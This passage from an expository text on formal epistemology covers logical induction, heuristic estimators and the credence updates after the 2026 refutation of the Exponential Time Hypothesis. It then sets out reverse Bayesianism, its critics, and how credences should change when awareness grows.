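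Logical inductors also fail to meet Gaifman's 1964 requirement that a reasoner's credence in a general claim approach 1 as it sees more and more of the claim's instances, eventually covering all of them. For example, if every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes but this cannot be proved, a logical inductor's credence in the general claim will settle below 1. Other researchers had already shown that no computable method can meet Gaifman's requirement together with some other modest ones.

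Nor does a logical inductor decide which sentences to think about, so it does not answer Savage's question about the cost of thinking.

### Estimates from arguments, and choices from promises

Guarantees about infinite sequences may be of little help to a mathematician who wants to estimate one quantity now. In 2022 Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed searching for a *heuristic estimator*, an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity and a list of arguments about it and returns a best guess. By default it uses the *presumption of independence*, treating two things as unrelated until an argument shows how they are connected.

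Twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, show how this works. Near one billion, about 1 number in 20.7 is prime. If the primality of n and the primality of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about 1 number in 20.7², or 429. The estimate then changes with each argument about common factors.

| Argument added | Estimated frequency of twin primes near one billion |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 429 |
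| If n is odd, so is n + 2 | 1 in 215 |
| If n is not a multiple of 3, n + 2 is a multiple of 3 half the time | 1 in 286 |
| If n is not a multiple of 5, n + 2 is a multiple of 5 a quarter of the time | 1 in 305 |

The first argument doubles the estimate, because an odd number is twice as likely to be prime as an arbitrary one. The second lowers it, because only a third of arbitrary numbers are multiples of 3. Repeating this for all the larger primes brings the estimate to about 1 in 325, the value number theorists expect. This does not prove that there are infinitely many twin primes.

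Each revision an estimator makes has a stated reason that others can check, whereas a logical inductor's price may reflect the past success of traders whose methods nobody understands. But an estimator's output depends on which arguments it receives. If someone supplied only the argument about odd numbers, its estimate would be 1.5 times what it should be. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list properties that a good estimator should have, but leave open whether any algorithm has them all.

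In Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer's theory of *bounded inductive rationality* (2023), an agent faces an endless series of choices and considers hypotheses that each recommend an option and predict its reward. The agent must keep testing every hypothesis that an efficient program can compute, and follow those whose predictions hold up. Suppose it repeatedly has to choose between $2 and a ticket that pays $10 if a distant digit of π, different each time, is a 7. A hypothesis that always predicts $10 from the ticket is wrong about nine times in ten. The agent learns to value the ticket at $1 and take the $2. Unlike logical induction, this theory covers choices, but it too offers no guarantee about any single decision.

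### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, computer scientists had to revise their credences in many mathematical statements at once. The case concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some way of making n variables true or false satisfies a list of conditions, each of the form "this or this or this". Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which is that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. A stronger version, SETH, is roughly that as the conditions get longer, no algorithm does noticeably better than trying every combination.

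On 26 October, OpenAI published a proof that ETH is false. Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains the result. The new algorithm takes about 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. For every positive c, this exponent is below cn once n is large enough. SETH entails ETH, so SETH is false too.

Researchers cared about the two hypotheses because they had derived many other results from them. One result concerns the *orthogonal vectors* problem, which is to find, among N lists of 0s and 1s, two that never have a 1 in the same position. Comparing every pair takes about N² steps, and SETH entails that no algorithm does much better once the lists are long enough. Similarly, ETH entails that *Clique*, the problem of finding a large group of points in a network that are all connected to one another, takes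 time exponential in the number of points.

A researcher's revised beliefs about these results should depend on the direction of the entailments. If H entails R, refuting R also refutes H, but refuting H leaves R open. The argument about orthogonal vectors is an example. It splits the v variables of a SAT problem into two halves and lists all 2^(v/2) settings of each half. Each setting gets a list with one entry per condition, 0 if the setting satisfies that condition and 1 if it does not. Two settings, one from each half, solve the whole problem exactly when no condition has a 1 in both lists. An algorithm that handled N lists in N^1.8 steps would therefore solve SAT in about 2^(0.9v) steps. This was a reason to think no such algorithm exists, because it would have refuted SETH. SETH is false, so that reason is gone, but a fast algorithm for SAT does not by itself supply one for orthogonal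 vectors.

Clique is different because the entailment also holds in the other direction. One can write a Clique problem as a SAT problem whose number of variables grows only in proportion to the number of points. The new algorithm therefore solves Clique in less than exponential time, so the old bound for Clique is false.

Suppose that before October a researcher had the credences in the second column below. The other columns give her credence in each bound in each case.

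| Case | Credence in the case | Orthogonal vectors bound holds | Clique bound holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH and SETH both true | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| ETH true, SETH false | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Both false | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |

Her overall credence was 0.91 in the bound for orthogonal vectors and 0.90 in the bound for Clique. She already had a credence in ETH, so she can conditionalize on its refutation, which leaves only the last row. Her credence in the Clique bound drops to 0, and her credence in the orthogonal vectors bound drops to 0.50. Coherence had required the orthogonal vectors credence to be at least 0.70 while her credence in SETH was 0.70. Its remaining support never depended on SETH and includes the failure of everyone who has looked for a faster method.

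That support has weakened too. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes written two years earlier on why people believed several such conjectures. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The reasons given for believing that it can't be solved in much less than n² steps were that many people had tried and failed, and that Gasarch believed it himself. Anthropic has since found an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. It has also improved slightly on the n³ steps researchers thought necessary to find the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

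Fifteen to twenty other problems are equivalent to 3SUM, in the sense that a faster algorithm for any one of them gives a faster algorithm for all. A coherent researcher who knew this was equally confident that each problem was hard, and had to give up all these beliefs together. Orthogonal vectors is not one of these problems, but people believe it is hard because similar attempts to find a faster algorithm have failed. If the researcher thinks a breakthrough on 3SUM was twice as likely if orthogonal vectors also has a faster algorithm as if it doesn't, her credence in the orthogonal vectors bound should fall again, from 0.50 to 0.33. She should not conclude that every conjecture of this sort is false, since Gasarch also notes that another one, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true.

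Some of the lost support came from expectations about research rather than from mathematics. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow granted that nobody could be completely confident of SETH, but argued that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it soon, so it was still evidence that some problems were extremely hard to solve faster. One example was computing edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another. A much faster algorithm for this would have refuted SETH, so even someone who thought SETH false had reason not to expect one soon. Since October 2026, finding such an algorithm no longer requires refuting a hypothesis that the whole field has failed to refute.

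Other credences should hardly move. ETH entails P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are not easy to solve, but few people believed P ≠ NP because of ETH. If the researcher's credence in P ≠ NP given that ETH is false was 0.95, the refutation of ETH lowers their credence in P ≠ NP only from 0.995 to 0.95. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm doesn't help with the Travelling Salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates far too many variables.

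The algorithm is also unlikely to make software for solving SAT problems faster. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of it will ever beat the method that practical SAT solvers already use.

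Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with a weaker conjecture, that for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(nᶜ) steps. ETH entailed this conjecture, so the conjecture has lost some support, but the new algorithm is far from refuting it. A researcher who already had a credence in the weaker conjecture can conditionalize as before, but one who first thought of it after ETH was refuted has no earlier credence to update.

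## Reverse Bayesianism and the old odds

Someone who thinks of a new hypothesis may have to lower their credences in the possibilities they were already considering. The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed that the old possibilities should keep the same odds against one another, however much credence the new ones are given.

### States as results of acts

Karni and Vierø describe each possibility as a *state*, which assigns one consequence to every act available to the agent. Suppose that on the morning of the failed tests the diagnosing system can undo the code change or repair the test machine, and that after either fix the checks will pass or fail. Two acts with two possible consequences each give four states. The system's original credences of 0.6 in faulty code and 0.4 in a faulty machine sum to 1, so it gave zero credence to the states in which both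 fixes would work or neither would.

| | Repairing the machine: checks pass | Repairing the machine: checks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing the change: checks pass | 0 | 0.60 |
| Undoing the change: checks fail | 0.40 | 0 |

Now the system realises that undoing the change could make the checks hang, which means that they would run forever without passing or failing. This is a new consequence, so the grid gains a row and a column and has nine states. Karni and Vierø's historical example is Columbus, who could not have listed "finding a new continent" among the possible results of his voyage. Discovering a consequence is an expansion, because the new states are incompatible with all the old ones. The system's new credences might be these:

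| | Repairing: pass | Repairing: fail | Repairing: hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing: pass | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Undoing: fail | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Undoing: hang | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0 |

The new states take 0.25, and the system multiplies its old credences by 0.75. The odds between the two original possibilities stay at 3 to 2. In general, if A and B are sets of old states with positive credence, and P+ stands for the agent's credences after the discovery, the rule is

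P(A)/P(B) = P+(A)/P+(B).

The rule applies to old states, and an everyday sentence does not always describe the same states before and after a discovery. The odds of "undoing the change works" to "repairing the machine works" were 0.60 to 0.40 and are now 0.45 to 0.40. The system still follows the rule, because "repairing the machine works" now also covers a new state, in which undoing the change would make the checks hang.

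Thinking of the expired certificate has a different effect on the grid. If the certificate has expired, neither fix will work, and the original grid already has a cell for that outcome, which the system gave credence 0. The system has discovered a *link*, a way for acts to have consequences it had thought impossible. Karni and Vierø illustrate this with French doctors in Panama, who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. Mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the bowls. The doctors knew about the bowls and the disease but did not believe that one could lead to the other.

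Karni and Vierø's rule lets the system raise the probability of the empty cell, "neither fix works", above zero, which conditionalization cannot do. If the system gives that state 0.20, the other two drop to 0.48 and 0.32, and their odds remain 3 to 2. Thinking of the certificate was an expansion by the definitions used so far, but in this model it only raises an existing state's probability above zero, because the model distinguishes possibilities by the results of acts and not by the causes of those results.

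Finally, the system thinks of renewing the certificate. Adding this third act is a refinement, because it splits each of the four old states in two according to whether renewal would work, giving eight states.

| Old state | Credence before | Renewing works | Renewing does not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only undoing the change works | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Only repairing the machine works | 0.32 | 0 | 0.32 |
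| Neither works | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

The rule requires each row to keep its old total. It would equally have allowed the system to split every row in half.

### What the theorem proves

Karni and Vierø derive credences from preferences among bets. They assume that before and after a discovery the agent satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility theory, such as not preferring X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. They add axioms that connect the earlier preferences with the later ones.

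For new consequences, the connecting axiom is *awareness consistency*. If two bets on the old states are extended so that they pay the same as each other in every new state, the agent must rank the extended bets as it ranked the originals. Suppose the system values money in proportion to its amount. Before it thinks of hanging checks, a ticket that pays $40 if only undoing the change works is worth $24 to it, and so is a ticket that pays $60 if only repairing the machine works. Afterwards, with neither ticket paying anything in the new states, both are worth $18. If the odds were no longer 3 to 2, the system would now prefer one of the tickets, which would violate the axiom.

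A similar axiom for new acts compares bets on old states with bets on the groups of finer states that replace them. Another axiom requires that discoveries not change how the agent ranks lotteries with known odds. Dominiak and Tserenjigmid proved in 2018 that this axiom follows from the others.

The *representation theorem* states that an agent satisfies the axioms exactly when it maximizes expected utility before and after the discovery, values the old consequences as it did before, and preserves the odds between old states. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Probabilistic Sophistication and Reverse Bayesianism*, later derived the same rule for odds from weaker axioms that do not require the agent to maximize expected utility. So the rule does not depend on expected utility theory, which people often violate in experiments.

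The theorem is valuable because it shows exactly which pattern of choices goes with the ratio rule, but it does not show that a rational agent has to satisfy awareness consistency. That axiom is very nearly the ratio rule restated for bets, and anyone who thinks a particular discovery should change the old odds will reject both.

Reverse Bayesianism also leaves open how much credence the new states should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory does not determine an agent's prior credences either. The comparison is fair, but a reverse Bayesian has to make a new choice at every discovery, while a standard Bayesian chooses a prior only once.

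An agent that follows the rule may still change its mind about what to do. Suppose passing checks are worth 1 to the system, failing checks 0 and hanging checks −1. Before the system thinks of hanging, undoing the change is worth 0.60 and repairing the machine 0.40. Afterwards, undoing the change is worth 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20 and repairing the machine still 0.40, so the system switches. Someone who saw only this switch could not tell whether the system had preserved its odds. Chambers and Hayashi (2018) criticized the model along these lines. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum summarize the criticism in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (2021): the model makes no single prediction about which available act an agent will choose after discovering a new consequence. By contrast, discovering a new act leaves the credence in each old state intact, so it can't reverse the agent's ranking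 of the acts it already had.

### Conditionalization run backwards

Conditionalization also preserves the odds among the possibilities that survive, as it did after the rerun of the checks. Karni and Vierø's rule does the same when possibilities appear instead of disappearing. One can write it as

P(A) = P+(A)/P+(all the old states).

The right-hand side is the new credence in A given that one of the old states obtains. If the system adopted the new credences of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20 and then learned that one of the fixes would work after all, conditionalizing would return it to 0.60 and 0.40, which is why the rule has "reverse" in its name.

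Philosophers know this version as *rigid extension*, which Richard Bradley defends in *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). Bradley applies it to propositions in general, without building them out of acts and consequences. Under rigid extension, an agent's new credences, conditional on its old possibilities, should equal its old credences. In an expansion, the old credences therefore all shrink by the same factor. In a refinement, the old possibilities still cover everything, so the old credences do not change. For example, someone with credence 4/5 that Jan is on the political left, who then distinguishes left-wing libertarians from left-wing authoritarians, must divide that 4/5 between the two. Wenmackers and Romeijn's "open-minded" Bayesianism relies on the same conservative idea.

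Reverse Bayesianism lacks some of what makes conditionalization attractive. Conditionalization gives a single answer, but under reverse Bayesianism, adding a new hypothesis could change credences of 0.60 and 0.40 to 0.48, 0.32 and 0.20, or to 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90, since both preserve the old 3:2 odds. Lewis's Dutch book argument for conditionalization also doesn't carry over directly, because an agent cannot plan how to respond to a particular hypothesis it has never considered.

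### Discoveries that rule out old states

Some discoveries add possibilities and also rule out others. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø, 2020) gives the example of an injured athlete deciding whether to take a painkiller. He is sure that without the drug he will be ready to compete next year but not next month. With it, he thinks he has an even chance of being ready next month, and otherwise expects to be ready next year. He then discovers that the drug is highly addictive. If he takes it, he will certainly not be ready next month, and he may never compete again.

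"Never competes again" is a new consequence, but the discovery also reduces the athlete's credence in being ready next month from 0.5 to 0. The original rule does not allow the drop to 0, because it assumes that every state with positive credence keeps some. Karni and colleagues weaken awareness consistency so that it covers only bets on states the agent considers possible both before and after the discovery. The agent then preserves the odds among the old states that survive. In the athlete's case only one survives, so there are no odds to preserve and the rule does not constrain his new credences.

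The athlete could reach the same credences in two steps, by first adding the new states and then conditionalizing on the fact that the drug rules out competing next month. The order matters if he has to decide whether to take the drug after the first step but before the second. He would still think the drug might get him ready for next month, and he may take it.

Karni and colleagues justify treating surviving hypotheses this way by saying that evidence can falsify a hypothesis but can otherwise only support one. This is a weak reason for leaving the odds unchanged, since support can change them. Rerunning the checks moved the odds of faulty code against a faulty machine from 3:2 to 27:2 without ruling out either hypothesis.

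### Narrowing the choice of new credences

Chakravarty and colleagues add an assumption that determines how to divide credence among the new states. The assumption, *act independence*, is that the result one act would have is statistically independent of the results the other acts would have. The agent then needs to know only how likely each act is to produce the newly discovered result.

In the grid with hanging checks, for example, suppose the system learns that undoing the change has a 0.25 chance of making the checks hang, and that repairing the machine has no chance of doing so. It had credence 0.40 that repairing the machine would work and 0.60 that it would not, so the new states get credences of 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 and 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15, as in the table. This is reasonable if the chance of hanging doesn't depend on which part is faulty.

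For the certificate, the same method gives the wrong answer. The system's credence that renewal would work is 0.18. Act independence would divide this among the old states in proportion to their credences, giving about 0.09 to "undoing the change and renewing the certificate would both work", 0.06 to "repairing the machine and renewing the certificate would both work", and 0.04 to "only renewing the certificate would work". But the system has good reason to put the whole 0.18 on "only renewing the certificate would work", since renewing a certificate does nothing for faulty code. Taken strictly, act independence already failed for the two original fixes, because the system was sure that exactly one of them would work.

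Chakravarty and colleagues do not claim that the assumption always holds. They think it plausible that whether fracking contaminates groundwater is independent of whether imported liquefied gas catches fire. By contrast, the risks of catching HIV from shared needles and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is. For such cases they replace independence with a correlation. If an old state has credence p, the new act has probability δ of a given result, and ρ is the correlation between the two, the credence that both hold is

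δp + ρ√(δ(1 − δ)p(1 − p)).

With p = 0.20 and δ = 0.18, the system needs a correlation of about 0.94 to arrive at 0.18. An agent probably couldn't estimate this correlation without first estimating the 0.18 directly.

### Slight doubt about the old credences

The ratio rule also assumes that the agent trusts its old odds. Schipper (2025) shows in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that even slight doubt about them can make an agent appear to break the rule.

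Suppose an agent considers two sets of credences for a statement p. It is 90% confident in the first, which gives p and not-p 1/2 each, and 10% confident in the second, which gives them 2/3 and 1/3. It acts on whichever set it trusts most, so it treats p as an even bet. Then it becomes aware of another statement, q, which splits each possibility in two. The agent can extend the first set to cover q in many ways that respect the ratio rule, depending on how it divides each half. It considers ten of these and spreads its 90% equally among them, giving each 9%. It considers only one extension of the second set, which keeps the full 10%. The agent now trusts that extension most, so it switches to odds of 2 to 1 on p.

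Each set of credences followed the rule, and so did the agent's confidence in the sets. Yet an outside observer sees the odds on p move from 1:1 to 2:1 because the agent thought of q. The initial doubt can be arbitrarily small. If it is 1% instead of 10%, the agent has to divide the other 99% among a hundred versions of the even set.

The apparent violation arises because the agent acts on a single set and ignores the rest. An agent that averaged over all the sets would have credence 0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1 × 2/3 ≈ 0.52 in p both before and after thinking of q. Schipper acknowledges that picking the most trusted set is not fully Bayesian, but compares it to how scientists test hypotheses. He presents the procedure as a generalization of the ratio rule for cases where a new idea makes people reconsider how they formed their old credences.

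### Whether people keep the ratios

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested the rule on 344 people in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe. The participants watched 20 draws from an urn containing 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190. Without knowing these numbers of balls, they estimated the probability of each prize under a payment scheme that rewarded honest answers. The experimenters then brought out a second urn, revealed that it contained a new prize, and emptied its 15 balls into the first. The new prize was 15 tokens in some groups and 375 in others. Only some groups had heard beforehand that new balls might be added.

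The true proportions of the two old prizes fell from 0.40 and 0.60 to 0.32 and 0.48, and the new prize made up the other 0.20. On average, participants lowered their estimates for the old prizes by 7 to 14 percentage points, depending on the group and the prize. In three of the four groups, the ratio between these estimates did not change systematically. In the group that had been warned and then saw the high prize, 61 people raised the ratio, 29 lowered it and 10 kept it constant, but most of the changes were small. Overall, only 68 of 343 people kept the ratio exactly the same, so reverse Bayesianism describes the average better than it describes individuals.

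In another experiment, 174 people at the University of Warwick each drew 30 marbles from each of four virtual urns, without knowing which colours to expect. After every draw they estimated how many of the urn's 100 marbles had each colour seen so far, and how many had colours not yet seen. Becker and colleagues compared the ratios between the estimates for the colours already seen just before and just after a third or fourth colour appeared. After correction for multiple testing, none of the nine comparisons showed a significant change. More people kept the ratio exactly than in the other experiment, but many did so by leaving their estimates unchanged, which a button on the screen made easy. When the third colour appeared in the second urn, 75 of 169 people kept the ratio, and 46 of them had not changed either estimate.

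Schipper also mentions a 2017 experiment in which he and Ma tested whether discoveries change people's attitudes to lotteries with known odds. They could not reject the hypothesis that attitudes stay the same, although the discoveries consisted only of additional outcomes in some of the lotteries.

These results support the rule in the case where it is easiest to defend. Nobody removed any balls marked 80 or 190, so anyone who understood the procedure had a good reason to keep the ratio between them. The experiments do not show what people do when a discovery casts doubt on the old odds. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2025) also looked at that case in *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events*. Participants again showed no systematic departure from the rule when the new situation contained parts of the old one. When the change might have replaced the old situation entirely, they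 eventually abandoned their earlier view of the situation for a completely different one.

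## When the old odds should change

The new balls in the urn experiment gave participants no reason to change the odds between the old prizes. Other discoveries are directly relevant to the possibilities an agent was already comparing. Steele and Stefánsson argue that reverse Bayesianism is not a general requirement of rationality, because an agent who makes such a discovery may rationally change the old odds.

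### New ideas that favour one side

In one of their examples, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He thinks the two are probably having an affair, though they might just be warm friends or acquaintances. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not crossed his mind. His credences might change like this:

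| | Affair | Warm friends | Acquaintances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| After, with no party planned | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| After, with a party planned | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| After, in total | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

The odds of an affair against a warm friendship were 16 to 3 and are now 17 to 28. The man has seen nothing new, but he has thought of a new explanation for what he saw, and it fits a friendship much better than an affair.

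Steele and Stefánsson apply the ratio rule to incompatible *basic propositions*, statements that contain no "not", "and" or "or". Karni and Vierø's own version covers only old states, so this example doesn't contradict it. In the row with no party, the odds of an affair against a warm friendship are still 16 to 3.

Refinement leaves no such way out, because the finer possibilities together cover exactly what the old ones did. In Steele and Stefánsson's cinema example, suppose the woman has credence 0.5 in a thriller and 0.5 in a comedy when she realizes that the language might be easy or hard to follow. She has always thought the cinema's owner simple-minded, so she gives credence 0.9 to easy language. She also associates easy language with thrillers, and has credence 0.7 in a thriller if the language is easy and 0.2 if it is hard. Her credence in a thriller is now

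0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65.

Both Karni and Vierø's rule and Bradley's rigid extension would have kept it at 0.5.

### Attempts to save the rule

A defender of the rule can reply that the discovery replaced the old propositions with different ones. Steele and Stefánsson consider this reply for special relativity. Nineteenth-century physicists could already ask whether every observer would measure the same speed of light, and Einstein's theory later made them more confident of it. On the defender's view, "every observer measures the same speed" now has an older version and a relativistic version, and the rule applies only to the older one. Steele and Stefánsson find this ad hoc, since the physicists themselves saw the question as unchanged. The reply is reasonable for the surprise party, where one can point to the old states. It fails for the film, since the easy and hard thrillers together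 are just the thrillers the woman had in mind before.

Another defence is that she is correcting a mistake. She knew what the owner was like, so she should have expected a simple film, and therefore a thriller, from the start. Steele and Stefánsson reply that she had most of what she needed for this inference but had not considered that a film's language can make it easy or hard. In their book they add that the example works even if her earlier credences were flawed. She found the flaw by becoming more aware, and it is unclear why anyone should preserve the ratios between credences they have just found to be flawed.

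The third defence divides the change into two stages. Awareness grows first, in line with the rule, and ordinary learning follows. In the film case, the first stage has to leave the woman's credence in the thriller at 0.5. Given her associations, this requires a credence of 0.6 in easy language, because 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. The second stage then raises 0.6 to 0.9, which brings the thriller to 0.65. But nothing happens between the stages to justify the rise. The woman knew about the owner all along and never had any reason to settle on 0.6. Steele and Stefánsson reject the second stage as spontaneous, unmotivated learning. Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, accepts that the ratio rule has exceptions but thinks it can still be part of a general procedure for revising credences.

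### Another tenant and another tails side

In these examples, the new idea is evidence for one old possibility over another. In *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) found a different problem, using two cases with the same formal structure.

In The Other Tenant, you are staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord living in the same flat. You hear someone singing in the shower and give credence 0.5 to the landlord and 0.5 to Bob. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so your credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant.

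In The Other Tails, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You have credence 0.5 in heads and 0.5 in tails. You believe the tails side always shows a lion, so your credence that a lion will land face up is also 0.5. Then you become aware that some ten-pence coins have Stonehenge on the tails side.

| | The Other Tenant | The Other Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Credences before | Landlord 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.5 |
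| Reasonable credences after | Landlord 0.4, Bob 0.4, other tenant 0.2 | Heads 0.5, lion 0.3, Stonehenge 0.2 |
| Odds that stay even | Landlord to Bob | Heads to tails |
| Odds that change | Landlord to "a tenant" | Heads to lion |

In both cases, preserving every ratio would give the new possibility a credence of 0. The singer is either the landlord or a tenant, so even odds between those two keep both at 0.5. Even odds between the landlord and Bob then keep Bob at 0.5 as well, which leaves nothing for the other tenant. The same reasoning gives Stonehenge a credence of 0. At least one ratio therefore has to change. In the flat, it seems natural to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely, which makes a tenant more likely than the landlord. The same approach would be absurd with the coin, since a fair coin doesn't become more likely to land tails because its tails side has more than one design.

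In an early draft, Steele and Stefánsson restricted the ratio rule to discoveries that are *evidentially irrelevant* to the two propositions, A and B. A discovery meets this condition if A and B are both incompatible with everything newly considered, or if the odds of A to B, given that one of the new propositions is true, equal the old odds. The restriction handles the surprise party well. Given a party, the odds of an affair to a warm friendship are 1 to 25, far from the old 16 to 3, so the rule does not apply.

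The restricted rule also gives the right answer in the flat case. The landlord and Bob are both incompatible with another tenant being the singer, so their odds must stay even, while the odds of the landlord to "a tenant" may change. But the rule gives the wrong answer in the coin case. Heads and a lion are both incompatible with Stonehenge, so their odds must also stay even, and if Stonehenge gets 0.2, heads drops to 0.4. Mahtani concludes that no formal restriction can separate the two cases, because they match in every respect that such a restriction could use.

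In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson respond by adding a second condition, that the credences in A and B must also stay the same conditional on the old possibilities. In the coin case, the credence in a lion given "heads or lion" falls from 0.5 to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so the rule no longer applies to heads and the lion. The repaired rule avoids the wrong answer but doesn't give the right one, because heads and tails fail the first condition and nothing requires their odds to stay even. Steele and Stefánsson accept that the rule is now a logical truth about when ratios stay the same, not a norm that could guide anyone, and they conclude that there is no general conservative rule for awareness growth.

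Adding your beliefs about chance isn't enough to separate the cases. You were certain that the coin had a 0.5 chance of landing tails, but you were equally certain that it had a 0.5 chance of showing a lion, so this alone doesn't determine which belief to give up. The difference is that you based your belief about the lion on your belief about tails, and not the other way round. In the flat example, you arrived at 0.5 for "a tenant" by thinking of Bob. Credences measure how strongly you hold each belief, but not which beliefs you based on which others.

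### Attitudes to possibilities not yet in mind

Mahtani's explanation is that you already had some attitude towards the other tenant and towards Stonehenge. People believe many things they are not thinking about. Someone who has not thought about giraffes all day still believes they are mammals, and a quiz contestant may know an answer but be unable to recall it. Such *dispositional attitudes* show in how a person would react or bet if the matter came up.

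Mahtani changes the story of the flat to argue that you can have attitudes towards possibilities you haven't thought of. While you listen to the singing, you run the kitchen tap and disturb the shower's water supply. The singer shouts at the landlord that he and Bob are tenants and have rights. If this is your first visit and the place looks like shared accommodation, you are only mildly surprised. If you have often stayed there and Bob and the landlord tell you all their news, you are astonished. You hadn't thought of another tenant in either version. Mahtani argues that if you had no attitude at all towards the idea, nothing would explain this difference in your reactions.

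This argument is suggestive but not conclusive. Once the idea comes up, your astonishment might come from other beliefs you already held, such as that these friends tell you everything. Mahtani also leaves open whether the earlier attitude was a credence or something else. If it was a credence, ordinary conditionalization can explain some of the changes. Suppose something in the singer's voice makes you think of another tenant. Your credence in "a tenant" may already have been higher conditional on a voice like that, so hearing it raises your credence. Seeing a Stonehenge coin brings Stonehenge to mind, but your credence in tails conditional on seeing such a coin was 0.5 all along.

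When an idea occurs to someone, there is no new evidence to conditionalize on. Mahtani points out that Bayesians face this difficulty anyway, since a philosopher may consider three claims for some time before noticing how they are related and changing her mind. Mahtani does not try to cover radically new concepts. The proposal is most plausible for possibilities an agent could easily have thought of, and less plausible for a nineteenth-century physicist's attitude to relativity.

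### Deciding what counts as the same possibility

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides awareness growth into two stages, which differ from the two in the defence above. The first, *awareness revision*, matches propositions in the new state of awareness with the same propositions in the old one. The second, *belief extension*, assigns credences, which a reformulated reverse Bayesianism can do once the first stage is complete.

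Before you thought of Stonehenge, "tails" and "lion" picked out a single possibility, and you now have to decide which of the two it corresponds to. If it is tails, you have split it into lion and Stonehenge, and the ratio rule keeps heads and tails at 0.5 each. If it is lion, you have added Stonehenge as a further possibility, and the rule keeps heads and lion equally probable. Roussos proposes that agents should make such identifications conservatively, preserving any earlier reasoning about the structure of their awareness that the discovery leaves intact. You can still think that a coin has two sides after discovering Stonehenge, which favours identifying the old possibility with tails. But discovering another tenant undermines the thought that two people live in the flat, so the proposal does not require you to preserve it.

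This is a better use of the idea that propositions can change their identity, because the agent now needs a reason for each identification. But Roussos works the proposal out only for a special case and calls it partial. It also moves most of the difficulty to the first stage, where the agent has to judge which parts of its earlier reasoning still stand. In the film case, the woman can easily identify thrillers and comedies across the discovery and still has good reason to change the odds between them, so the problem there isn't identification.

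### When one category becomes two

Pettigrew's *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows* gives another case against the rule, this time in its version for states. Someone classifies people's politics as liberal, centrist or conservative. She has no information about how common each position is, so she gives credence 1/3 to each for her friend Jan. She then learns that liberals can be either ordoliberals, who want the state to keep markets competitive, or classical liberals, who want it to interfere as little as possible. She still has no information about how common the positions are, so she gives credence 1/4 to each of the four. Her credence that Jan is a liberal rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and the odds of liberal to conservative go from 1:1 to 2:1.

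Her reason is that if she had known of all four positions, she would have started with a credence of a quarter in each. A critic could say that ordoliberalism is only a subcategory and should share the original third. Pettigrew replies that political movements compete to have their positions recognized as main categories, so the usual hierarchy doesn't show how many people hold each view.

He claims only that quarters are permissible, and a stronger claim would be hard to defend. Suppose she next learns to distinguish four kinds of conservative. By the same reasoning, she now assigns 1/7 to each of seven positions, and her credence that Jan is a conservative rises from 1/4 to 4/7, although she has learned nothing about Jan. If an agent always reasoned this way, its credences would depend on which positions it could distinguish.

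Whether the old odds should change depends on where the old credence came from. Suppose the diagnosing system realizes that a faulty test machine could have a full disk or bad memory. If it based its credence of 0.4 in a faulty machine on records of how often such machines fail, the new distinction is like the second design on the coin and should not change the 0.4. If it reached 0.4 by thinking of one way a machine can fail and judging how likely that was, discovering a second way is a reason to raise the credence.

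### What decisions, bets and accuracy require

Examples like these rely on intuitions about particular cases. Pettigrew also takes six existing arguments for conditionalization and works out what each implies for an agent whose awareness grows but who learns nothing else. Three of the arguments concern practical decisions or bets, and three concern accuracy. All six support conditionalization as the response to new evidence, but they support three different norms for awareness growth.

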